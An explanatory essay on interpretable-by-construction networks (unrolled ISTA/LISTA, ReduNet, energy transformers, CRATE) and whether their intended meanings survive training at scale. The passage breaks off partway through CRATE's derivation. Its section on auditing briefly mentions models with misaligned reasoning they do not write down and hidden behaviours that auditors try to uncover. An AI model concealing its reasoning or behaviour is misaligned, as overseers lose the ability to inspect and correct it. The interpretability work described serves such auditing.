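# Do networks that are interpretable by construction stay interpretable as they scale?

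## What does it mean for a network to be interpretable by construction?

A neural network is interpretable by construction when its architecture or training objective gives its parts an intended meaning before training starts. A designer might make each layer carry out one step of a known algorithm, tie an internal variable to the concept "sports", or allow so few connections that a person can follow them from input to output. Engineers usually train a network without such a plan, and researchers try to work out afterwards what its parts do, an approach called post-hoc interpretability.

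Researchers have long built small statistical models whose parts have meanings chosen in advance, but doing this for large language models is fairly new. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey the language-model designs in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* and report that most have been tested only at small or moderate size. It is therefore unclear what trade-offs these designs require as networks grow, and whether the parts of the trained network still have their intended meanings.

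### Networks, transformers and scale

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It turns its input into a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies that by tables of weights, applies simple nonlinear functions, and repeats this through many layers. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and typically outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training loss measures how poor these predictions are. At each position the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and the training loss is the average over all positions. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it gave it one quarter. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average.

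Most large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, h, for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has two blocks. In the attention block, each position scores how relevant the other positions are and takes in a weighted average of what they carry. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, computing a large set of intermediate numbers, the neurons, and turning them back into a vector of the original length. Neither block overwrites h. A residual connection adds the block's output to what was already there, so that, leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

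h ← h + Attention(h), then h ← h + MLP(h)

The vector is therefore a running total, known as the residual stream. A single neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to this total (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). After the last layer, the network compares h with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the resulting scores, called logits, into the probabilities.

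Scaling means increasing the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the computation used for training, which is roughly proportional to the product of the other two. As these grow, loss falls smoothly enough that laboratories fit curves to small training runs and extrapolate to larger ones. Comparing two designs at one size gives only one point on each design's curve, so it doesn't show whether the gap between them stays the same or widens with scale.

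### Why ordinary networks are opaque

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes black boxes that are secret from those that are too complicated for anyone to understand. Publishing a model's weights removes only the secrecy. Someone with a transformer's weights can recompute every step and still not know what the numbers represent, because training rewarded only low loss.

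Researchers first looked for meaning in individual neurons, and early results were discouraging. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but when d is in the thousands, it can fit vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore give each of a great many features its own direction, with only a little interference between them. Any one neuron would then take part in many unrelated features.

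That account is now in dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the original evidence, some of which Cammarata helped produce. Based on preliminary audits of one open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition, but in the residual stream.

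Readable neurons would not by themselves make a large model readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to keep the loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell with size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. So even if each neuron had a clear description, explaining a single prediction could take more and more descriptions as models grow.

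### Explaining afterwards, or building the meaning in

Much post-hoc work on language models looks for meaningful directions in a model's internal vectors instead of studying individual neurons. A probe is a small classifier trained on a finished network's internal vectors to test whether a concept can be read off them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild those vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers then try to name the entries. Anthropic (2025) described its programme of this sort as having two steps, first identifying the features and then describing the circuits through which they interact.

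The main complaint against these tools is that what they find may not be what the model uses in its computation. A probe can detect a concept with perfect accuracy even if the model ignores it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, and add that sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds produce different sets of features. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable-by-construction models, so they have a stake in the criticism, though others ran most of the experiments they cite. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026), which comes from outside that dispute, describes a single direction that does not stand for one concept. Adding it to a model's internal vectors at four different strengths steers the model towards four different tasks.

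Rudin had objected more generally that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%.

Gao and colleagues draw the line at whether the model uses the interpretable part to compute its output. Deleting a probe leaves the output unchanged, whereas changing a variable in a built-in design changes it. This is an advantage, but it doesn't establish what the part contains. The designer fixes the structure and training sets the parameters, so the intended semantics (what the designer says a layer, variable or connection does or stands for) is a hypothesis about the trained network that has to be checked.

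### Three different promises

People use "interpretable" for at least three properties that a design can have separately.

- **A known mathematical step.** Each layer performs an operation with a definite description, such as one iteration of an optimization algorithm. CRATE, a transformer-like network whose blocks come from a compression objective, makes this promise.
- **A named concept.** A particular variable stands for something a person can recognise. Concept bottlenecks, which are layers of variables tied to human-named concepts, make this one.
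- **A traceable computation.** The parts that produce a given output are few enough to follow. Networks with most of their connections removed aim at this.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, drew a similar set of distinctions for simpler models. Simulatability means that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. In a linear model with a hundred thousand sensible inputs, every weight has a meaning, but the model is far too big to hold in mind. A compact network may be easier to follow than a deep decision tree. The meaning of a weight can also change with the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether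 the model also has inputs for age or weak immunity. Lipton's remaining category, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably settles on a unique solution. A layer that copies a step of a well-understood algorithm does not provide algorithmic transparency, because the training of the network around it can be as poorly understood as that of any other network.

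A toy network is enough to show one promise holding while another fails. Suppose it reads a text and counts two things, sports words (s) and male pronouns (g), and its only layer computes

z = 0.8s + 0.6g

The layer performs a known mathematical step, projecting the point (s, g) onto the direction (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying that direction by z gives the point on its line closest to the input. Training picked the direction, but the operation would be a projection with any direction of length one. Suppose the designer labels z "sports". A text with three sports words and no male pronouns gives z = 2.4, but so does a text with no sports words and four male pronouns. The label is therefore false, even though the layer computes the projection correctly. The computation is easy to trace because it consists of two multiplications and an addition, but tracing it does not correct the label. Tracing would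 expose the error with inputs this simple, but is less likely to do so when the inputs are the output of thirty earlier layers.

### Causal and semantic faithfulness

The same toy example shows why we need to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. If the network adds 2z to its score for the word "stadium", an explanation would attribute 4.8 points of that score to the variable "sports" for either text. Setting z to zero lowers the score by 4.8, as predicted. The explanation therefore has causal faithfulness, which means it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a variable inside the model. It lacks semantic faithfulness because the human description attached to the variable is not true of it.

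Madsen and colleagues use this same case, a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender, and break the two properties into testable conditions. The causal conditions are that the variable helps compute the output, that the predicted change in a logit matches the observed change to within a stated tolerance, and that the model encountered this kind of intervention in training. Without that training, the response shows only how the model behaves on inputs it never learned to handle. The semantic conditions are that the description is accurate and that the named variables together account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, with the remainder reported. They claim only that a model meeting all these conditions is interpretable with respect to certain questions, and most of its attention heads and neurons may remain as obscure as before.

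Losing the semantic half is more dangerous for an inspector, because the explanation would still pass every numerical test. Someone checking whether the toy network relies on gender would find no variable with that name and clear the network. Information that a concept variable carries beyond what its name describes, such as gender here, is called leakage.

### Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

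Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known defender of the view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. She calls the trade-off a myth and illustrates this with a widely reproduced chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. The chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability".

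Two cases support this argument. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs, but three short rules based on age and number of past crimes predict about as well. In a project to forecast failures in New York's power grid, algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The large gains came when engineers could read a simple model, spot errors in the data and correct them. The argument is that interpretability improves accuracy because people working on real projects can revise their data, whereas benchmark datasets stay fixed.

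There is also a theoretical reason to expect simple models to do well. For many datasets, a large number of different models fit about equally well. The larger this collection, called the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. In an interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin connects this to noise, explaining that records of loans, crimes or illnesses are statistically too noisy to support a very complex model, so a simple one performs no worse.

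Rudin's strongest claims are about structured data, tables in which each column already means something, such as age or number of previous strokes. Rudin and colleagues say that neural networks have the advantage on raw data, where a single pixel or word tells little. They maintain that interpretable networks can match black boxes on images too, but there they use "interpretable" in a weaker sense, such as giving a visual account of intermediate steps. They also grant that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, particularly in very small models. Even on tables, interpretability may require longer training. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods across 216 tabular datasets and found that those that explicitly optimize for sparse structure took significantly longer to train.

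The noise argument seems weak for text, which is raw data. Language models keep predicting better as they grow and train on more text, so the text evidently supports the complexity.

The opposing view starts from how training works. Training searches a set of possible functions for one with low loss. A constraint removes some of those functions, and the best one left cannot fit the training data better than the best in the full set. Gao and colleagues describe a "severe" trade-off in the history of the field, when transparent models were too weak for language. They also see drawbacks in each current approach. Holding variables to human concepts imposes an "alignment tax", since it may require extra supervision or make the network less expressive, and networks with few connections lose capability. Rudin's side can answer that this argument doesn't show how large the loss is, and that it might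 be zero if the Rashomon set for language contains an interpretable model. But training would also have to find that model with a feasible amount of compute. Whether it can is an empirical question, and evidence from tabular data on patients or defendants does not carry over to language.

### Three tests

Three tests apply to every design from here on.

The first is the performance gap, the difference in loss or accuracy between the interpretable design and an ordinary network of similar size, data and compute. How the gap changes with scale matters more than its value at any one size. A developer could accept a small constant gap, but one that widens with scale would rule out the design for the large systems people most want to inspect.

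The next question is whether the intended semantics survive. Answering it requires measuring trained networks at more than one size to check whether the layer still performs its step, the variable still represents its concept and little else, and the path is still short enough to follow. A derivation cannot show any of this because it describes the network before training has set the weights.

The last test is whether the design helps an auditor find or rule out behaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed. The fair comparison is with post-hoc tools applied to an ordinary model, and those tools keep changing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of decomposing networks completely towards nearer-term safety uses, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down. Shone and Dunlap found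 that the neurons of ordinary finetuned models already help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours. To be worth any loss in performance, a network built to be interpretable has to give an auditor more help than that, or more reliable help.

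## How can a network layer be derived from an optimization problem?

An optimization algorithm repeats one short calculation many times, and a deep network applies the same kind of layer many times. A designer can therefore build an unrolled network, whose layers are the first few rounds of the algorithm, and let training adjust some of the quantities in them. Before training, the designer knows exactly what each layer computes and what every matrix in it is for. The standard example comes from sparse coding.

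### Sparse coding and ISTA

Sparse coding describes a signal x as a sum of a few patterns, called atoms, from a dictionary. The atoms are the columns of a matrix D, the code z lists how much of each atom to use, and the reconstruction is Dz. Sparse autoencoders compute such codes for the vectors of a network that has already been trained, but in the networks discussed here, the layers themselves compute the code.

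A dictionary often has more atoms than the signal has dimensions, so many different codes reconstruct the signal equally well. The LASSO objective chooses among them by adding a charge for the size of the code:

F(z) = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z. Its slope stays at λ all the way down to zero, so an atom that would lower the first term by less than λ per unit gets a coefficient of exactly zero. A squared penalty flattens near zero, so it would leave many tiny coefficients instead.

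ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, minimizes F by repeating two operations. The first is a gradient step on the reconstruction error, with step size η:

v = z − ηDᵀ(Dz − x)

The second handles the penalty, which has a kink at zero and so no gradient there. ISTA moves every entry of v towards zero by ηλ and stops at zero if the entry would cross it. If the codes have to be non-negative, any negative entry also becomes zero, and the operation is ReLU(v − ηλ), where ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Putting the two operations together and collecting terms gives

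z ← ReLU(Sz + Wx − ηλ), with S = I − ηDᵀD and W = ηDᵀ

This is a linear map followed by a ReLU, the form of an ordinary network layer. The matrix W compares the signal with each atom. S carries the previous code forward and makes overlapping atoms suppress each other, and ηλ acts as a bias.

A dictionary with two atoms, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), is enough to show the suppression at work. Let the signal be (1, 0), which matches the first atom exactly, and take η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. For this signal the layer computes

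z₁ ← ReLU(0.5z₁ − 0.3z₂ + 0.45)

z₂ ← ReLU(−0.3z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.25)

| Step | Code (z₁, z₂) | Objective F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.500 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.25) | 0.170 |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.24) | 0.135 |
| 3 | (0.678, 0.19) | 0.120 |
| 10 | (0.884, 0) | 0.095 |
| Limit | (0.9, 0) | 0.095 |

The first step switches on the wrong atom, because (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the signal and nothing suppresses it yet. As z₁ grows, the −0.3 in the second line pushes z₂ down, and at the tenth step z₂ reaches zero and stays there. z₁ ends at 0.9 because the penalty shrinks every active coefficient a little. A network with only the first layer would leave both atoms on.

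If 1/η is larger than the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, no ISTA step raises F, and the codes converge to a minimum for any signal. The example meets this condition, since 1/η is 2 and the largest eigenvalue is 1.6. The guarantee depends on S and W having exactly the values that the formulas give them.

### LISTA: learning the steps

ISTA can need many iterations, which made it too slow for uses such as real-time object recognition. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, kept the form of the step but fixed the number of steps in advance and learned W, S and the thresholds through training. They called the result LISTA, for learned ISTA. The network uses the same S in every layer. They computed the best code for each training signal with a slow, exact method, then trained the network to make its final output match that code.

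Gregor and LeCun compared LISTA with FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA, on 10 × 10 patches of natural images, using dictionaries of 100 and 400 atoms. FISTA needed 18 iterations to match the error of a single LISTA iteration with the smaller dictionary, and 35 with the larger one. They also made a learned version of a second algorithm, coordinate descent, and used its codes to classify handwritten digits. Ten learned iterations gave an error rate of 1.42%, compared with 1.33% for exact codes, and took about an eighteenth of the computing time.

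LISTA is faster than ISTA because it only has to work for signals like those in its training data, whereas ISTA has to work for every possible signal. Gregor and LeCun acknowledged that LISTA is not guaranteed to approach the best code if it runs for more steps than it had in training. With many iterations and randomly initialized matrices, their learned version of coordinate descent did worse than the original algorithm.

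Later work tried to recover the convergence guarantee. Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) report in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* that other researchers proved some weights make unrolled ISTA converge, but gave no procedure guaranteed to find them. One remedy is to learn fewer parameters, which makes the network less flexible. Another, called safeguarding, checks each layer's output while the network is in use and replaces the learned step with an ordinary step of the algorithm if it fails a test of progress. Hadou and colleagues instead add a constraint during training, requiring each layer to make progress on average. They prove that the outputs of such a network keep returning to a region near the optimum, for problems drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

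A designer can also protect part of a layer by not training it. In image reconstruction, engineers often know the physics that turned the true image β into the measurements y, and can write it as a matrix X. Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2019), in *Neumann Networks for Linear Inverse Problems in Imaging*, describe unrolled networks whose layers compute

β ← β − η[Xᵀ(Xβ − y) + R(β)]

The term with X moves the image towards agreement with the measurements, and it still does so after training because X never changes. R is a trained neural network. It is meant to be the gradient of a function that measures how unlike a natural image β is, but an unrestricted network may not be the gradient of any function. Language has no counterpart to the matrix X, so a language model built this way would have to learn nearly everything.

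### ReduNet: layers without backpropagation

LISTA's training uses backpropagation, the standard method of working backwards through the layers to find how each weight affects the loss. *ReduNet* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates every weight of a classification network directly from the training data, one layer at a time.

Their objective uses the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits per vector it takes to store a set of vectors to a given precision ε. For m vectors of n dimensions, arranged as the columns of a matrix Z, it is

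R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (n/mε²)ZZᵀ)

The rate is higher when the vectors spread out in more directions. Chan and colleagues want it to be high for the whole dataset and low within each class, so they maximize the overall rate minus the average rate of the classes.

Four unit vectors in the plane, two in each class, give a small example with ε² = 0.5. If all four point the same way, the overall rate and the average rate within the classes are both 1.16 bits, so the difference is zero. If the classes point in perpendicular directions, the average within them is still 1.16 bits, but the overall rate rises to 1.58, so the difference is 0.42. Chan and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions and fine enough precision, the difference is largest when the classes lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces and each class spreads out within its own subspace. The usual training loss for classifiers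 tends to squeeze each class to a single point instead.

Each ReduNet layer takes one gradient step uphill on this difference:

z ← z + η(Ez − Σⱼ γⱼπⱼ(z)Cⱼz), rescaled to length one

The matrix E is computed from all the training vectors at that layer, and it pushes vectors apart. Each Cⱼ is computed with the same kind of formula, but only from the vectors in class j. It picks out roughly the part of z that lies outside that class's subspace, so subtracting this part moves z toward the subspace. The factor γⱼ is the share of the training data in class j. A new input has no label, so the layer estimates the probability πⱼ that it belongs to class j from the size of Cⱼz, with a smaller Cⱼz giving a higher probability. To build the network, the designer computes one layer's matrices, passes the training data through that layer, and uses the output to compute the next layer's matrices. When Chan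 and colleagues required that shifting an image should not change its class, the matrices became convolutions, the sliding filters that designers usually choose for image networks.

An earlier version of the work, *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020), expressed a strong belief that the approach could scale to real-world datasets. The experiments in *ReduNet* were still small. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, a 30-layer network built from 500 images classified 89.8% of test images correctly. Backpropagation on the full training set, with an extra output layer, raised this to 97.8%. The same architecture reached 93.2% when backpropagation started from random weights, so the construction was useful as a starting point. But backpropagation adjusted the matrices to improve classification without keeping them equal to the formulas that had given them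 their meaning, so only the 89.8% network's layers are certain to do what the derivation describes.

Plain gradient steps also sometimes converged so slowly that the network needed hundreds of layers. Separating three clusters of points in three dimensions took about two hundred. Chan and colleagues expected the basic design to work only when each class lies close to a flat subspace or a simple bell-shaped cloud. Photographs of dogs, for example, don't fit either shape. *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function* (2025) refines the design by replacing the coding-rate formula with a closer approximation that adapts at each layer.

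The objective itself also has problems when there are many classes. *Efficient Maximal Coding Rate Reduction by Variational Forms* (2022) reports results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Maximizing the objective directly gave a rate difference of 226 on the training data and a test accuracy of 24%. Using an approximate version gave a lower rate difference, 218, but a test accuracy of 59%. A network can therefore score very well on the objective and still fail to separate the classes, which the objective was chosen to achieve.

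### Finding an energy that a transformer descends

With ISTA and ReduNet, the objective comes first and the architecture follows from it. Other researchers start with the transformer and look for an objective, called an energy, that each layer would lower as it updates the token vectors. The energy is a single number computed from the whole set of vectors.

Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, found such an energy for a simplified transformer layer. For attention, they used

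E₁ = −Σᵢⱼ exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) + ½Σᵢ‖yᵢ‖²

where yᵢ is the vector of token i. The first sum falls as tokens move closer together, with nearby pairs counting most, and the second keeps the vectors from growing. A suitable descent step on E₁ replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. If the vectors all have the same length, the weights are exactly those of softmax attention, the standard kind. The layer's second part gets an energy of its own, and the ReLU enters as a step that forbids negative values, much as it does in ISTA with non-negative codes.

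Combining the parts is harder, because a step that lowers one energy may raise the other. If one energy is lowest at 1 and the other at −1, alternating steps move the vector back and forth, so it never settles at the best compromise. Yang and colleagues prove that the total energy still falls as long as the vectors are outside a region around the optimum, and that this region shrinks as the steps get smaller.

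For a linear update Wz to be a gradient step on some energy, the weight matrix W must also be symmetric, meaning that its entry in row i, column j equals the one in row j, column i. Some asymmetric matrices still lower an energy without following its gradient, but others cannot lower any energy. For example, the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) moves every point at right angles to its position. Repeated in tiny steps, this carries a point around a circle and back to where it began, so no energy can fall the whole way, because it must return to its starting value. In attention, symmetry means that a pronoun's score for a noun must equal the noun's score for the pronoun. Ordinary transformers use separate query and key matrices, which allow the two scores to differ. Yang and colleagues left the asymmetric case largely open, though they cite work suggesting that symmetric weights can imitate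 asymmetric ones if the vectors are made longer.

Their experiments used 12-layer networks with symmetric weights on two sets of labelled reviews. Averaged over 200 test examples, the energy fell from layer to layer, both with random weights and after 2,000 training steps. This suggests that the conditions on step size and region are not too demanding in practice, but it does not show whether a standard transformer lowers any such energy.

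Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, took the energy as fixed and changed the transformer to fit it. Their design departs from the standard one in several ways:

- It has no separate value matrix, the one that normally determines what information a token passes on. The query and key matrices do that job too.
- Attention has an extra term, through which each token also receives information from the tokens that attend to it.
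- The MLP uses a single matrix, once to compute the neurons and again, transposed, to turn them back into a vector.
- One block runs repeatedly in place of a stack of different layers. If every layer had its own weights it would also have its own energy, and lowering one need not lower the next.

In return, Hoover and colleagues can prove that the energy never rises when the updates are infinitely small. They trained the network to fill in images with half their patches hidden, which it did in 12 steps. The MLP's weights act as stored memories, which the network's decoder can turn into image patches.

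In a language model, the tokens that attend to a given token come later in the text, so the extra attention term would pass back information from the words the model is supposed to predict. *NRGPT* (2025) removes this term by giving each token its own energy and differentiating that energy with respect to that token alone. The weights remain tied. According to *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026), the query and key matrices again replace the usual value and output matrices, and every iteration uses the same weights. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) derives similar weight tying by treating each half of a layer as a single gradient step.

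Some recent work drops the conditions on the weights. *YuriiFormer* (2026) treats attention as an optimization step on an energy of interaction between tokens, and the MLP as a step on an energy of each token separately. It then uses faster optimization methods to design new layers. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) does something similar and describes its energy as a "surrogate". The interaction part of that energy does not contain the layer's weights, and the attention block can have any weights, so the construction does not ensure that the block's output points in a direction that lowers the energy. The optimization view may still be useful for designing architectures, but it gives an auditor no fact about the trained network to rely on.

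### Expressing an algorithm and carrying it out

An architecture can express an algorithm if some setting of its weights performs that algorithm. LISTA can express ISTA because its weights can be set to the ISTA matrices. But training may select weights that don't perform ISTA or any other descent algorithm, because the loss measures only the final code. Suppose a three-layer network with separate weights in each layer receives the signal from the worked example and produces (0, 5), then (7, 2), then (0.9, 0). Its loss on that signal is zero, even though the outputs of its first two layers are far from the answer. Hadou and colleagues show a similar pattern in a trained network, whose estimates wander before jumping close to the optimum in the last layer or two.

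*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), argues that convolutional networks and transformers can all be interpreted as unrolled optimization algorithms that compress their data. Its authors include developers of ReduNet and of the transformer-like CRATE. Because this interpretation covers nearly every successful architecture, it cannot by itself show whether a particular network carries out the algorithm.

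*Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (2023) studies transformers that receive example inputs and outputs in their prompt and have to predict the output for a new input. It shows that some weights make the network improve its prediction by gradient descent, one step per layer, and separately examines whether training leads to those weights. If one block of the value matrix is held at zero, the gradient-descent weights are a stationary point of the training loss, where the gradient of the loss is zero. If that block is free to change, the stationary point described in the paper performs a different algorithm, which alternates gradient steps with transformations of the inputs.

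Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, make the same point about energy-based transformers, whose learned weights need not meet the conditions under which the energy falls. They propose training transformers under a constraint that each layer reduce the expected loss by a set fraction. But this constraint applies to the task loss, not the energy used to derive the layer. A network that satisfies it improves its predictions steadily from layer to layer, but its layers may take quite different steps from those in the derivation.

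## How does CRATE derive a transformer from a compression objective?

CRATE, short for coding rate transformer, extends the objective behind ReduNet and has layers much like a transformer's. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) apply the objective to the tokens of a single input, such as the patches of one image, and learn the matrices by backpropagation. In a longer version of the paper, Yu and colleagues explain that they wanted an objective they could justify before deriving an architecture from it. Yang and colleagues and Hoover and colleagues had instead started from the transformer and looked for an energy function. Yu and colleagues argue that an energy function found this way is usually too complicated to interpret, so it remains unclear what a good representation would look like.

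### The coding rate of two tokens

Let Z be a matrix whose columns are the N token vectors of one input, each with d dimensions. The coding rate has the same formula as in ReduNet:

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + αZZᵀ), with α = d/(Nε²)

As before, R is in bits per token and ε is the precision. The formula treats the tokens as samples from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero. A small example shows how the formula behaves. With two tokens in two dimensions and ε = 0.5, α is 4.

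If the tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), ZZᵀ is the identity matrix. I + 4ZZᵀ then has 5s on its diagonal, so its determinant is 25 and R is ½ log₂ 25, or 2.32 bits. If the tokens instead lie on a line through the origin, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), ZZᵀ has 2 and 0 on its diagonal. The determinant of I + 4ZZᵀ is then 9 × 1 = 9, and R is 1.58 bits. The second pair takes fewer bits to store, even though its points are farther apart, because one coordinate is always zero.

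Replacing ZZᵀ with ZᵀZ leaves the determinant unchanged. The entries of ZᵀZ are the dot products between tokens. For the pair on a line, the calculation becomes 5 × 5 − 4 × 4 = 9, where each 4 is the dot product of one token with the other. Attention scores are also dot products between tokens, which is why a transformer-like block can be derived from this formula.

### Sparse rate reduction

Yu and colleagues look for token vectors that maximize an objective they call sparse rate reduction:

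R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

On its own, the first term would be highest for tokens scattered evenly in every direction, whatever the input was. The second term asks for order within that spread. ReduNet relied on class labels to say which vectors belonged together, but nobody labels the patches of an image or the words of a text this way. Yu and colleagues therefore assume that each token lies near one of K subspaces of p dimensions. A matrix Uₖ, with p perpendicular columns of length one, describes the k-th subspace, and UₖᵀZ gives the tokens' coordinates within it. The compression term adds up the coding rates of these coordinates:

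Rᶜ(Z) = Σₖ ½ log₂ det(I + β(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ)), with β = p/(Nε²)

Yu and colleagues use the sum as an upper bound on the true coding rate, which nobody can calculate. The true rate depends on how the tokens of an input vary together, but the model specifies only how each token is distributed by itself.

The last term is a penalty of λ for each nonzero entry of Z. Without it, rotating the tokens and the subspaces together would not change the objective. The penalty favours the rotation that aligns the subspaces with the coordinate axes, because each token then needs only a few nonzero entries. The table shows the objective for two tokens and two one-dimensional subspaces, with ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. In the first two rows, the subspaces are the coordinate axes.

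| Tokens | R | Rᶜ | Nonzero entries | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.32 | 1.58 | 2 | 0.54 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1.58 | 1.16 | 2 | 0.22 |
| First pair, with tokens and subspaces turned by 45° | 2.32 | 1.58 | 4 | 0.34 |

### From the compression term to attention

Each CRATE layer works on the objective in two half-steps. The first lowers Rᶜ, and the second optimizes R and the sparsity penalty together. Alternating is already an approximation, since a step that improves one part of the objective can make another worse.

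For the first half-step, write Aₖ = UₖᵀZ for the coordinates in subspace k, and Gₖ = AₖᵀAₖ for the dot products between them. Up to a constant that the step size can absorb, the gradient is

∇Rᶜ = β Σₖ UₖAₖ(I + βGₖ)⁻¹

The factor Aₖ(I + βGₖ)⁻¹ is what remains of each token's coordinates after a regularized regression has predicted them from those of all the tokens. A step against the gradient therefore removes some of what a token does not share with the others. The inverse takes a lot of computation because every layer needs a separate one for each subspace. Yu and colleagues turn this gradient into an attention block by making five changes.

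1. They replace the inverse with the start of its series expansion, I − βGₖ. This is the matrix version of replacing 1/(1 + x) with 1 − x.
2. They replace the dot products Gₖ in the result with softmax(Gₖ), which turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one. Their reason is that tokens from different subspaces should not help to predict one another, and the softmax gives most weight to similar tokens.
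3. They replace ΣₖUₖUₖᵀZ with Z. This is exact if the subspaces are mutually perpendicular and the tokens lie within them.
4. The first three changes give the update (1 − κβ)Z + κβ·MSSA(Z), where κ is the step size. In the final layer they drop both coefficients and use Z + MSSA(Z).
5. When they build the network, they replace the matrices Uₖ that carry each head's result back to d dimensions, along with the factor β, with a separate trainable matrix W.

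MSSA stands for multi-head subspace self-attention, and before the last change its formula is

MSSA(Z) = β Σₖ UₖAₖ softmax(AₖᵀAₖ)

This is multi-head attention with one head per subspace. A standard head has separate query and key matrices to set the attention weights and a value matrix to compute what the tokens pass on. CRATE uses Uₖᵀ for all three. Yu and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton had already suggested making the three matrices equal.

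The tokens (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) illustrate the compression when the subspaces are the two axes, β = 1 and κ = 0.5. In the head for the first axis, both coordinates are 1, so their average is 1. In the head for the second axis, the coordinates are 0.2 and −0.2. The first token's softmax weights there are 0.52 and 0.48, so its weighted average is only 0.008. The update before the fourth change moves this token to (1, 0.104), about half as far from the first axis. Z + MSSA(Z) gives (2, 0.208), which has the same direction but twice the length. Normalization layers in front of each block rescale the tokens.

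The fifth change, the separate matrix, has a practical purpose. Yu and colleagues report that it made training much faster and raised accuracy on the ImageNet image collection from 63.3% to 70.8%.

### From sparsity to the block that replaces the MLP

The second half-step should lower λ‖Z‖₀ − R(Z). The gradient of R again contains an inverse, and this time Yu and colleagues avoid it with a dictionary D, a d × d matrix that is orthogonal or nearly so. They assume that the output of the attention half-step, Y, equals DZ. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects the tokens, so Z has about the same coding rate as Y. R(Z) is therefore roughly constant, and the remaining task is to find the code Z with the fewest nonzero entries.

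This is the sparse coding problem from the previous section, and they simplify it further. They replace the count of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values, replace the requirement that DZ equal Y with a squared error, and restrict the code to non-negative numbers. The layer then takes a single ISTA step:

Z ← ReLU(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ)

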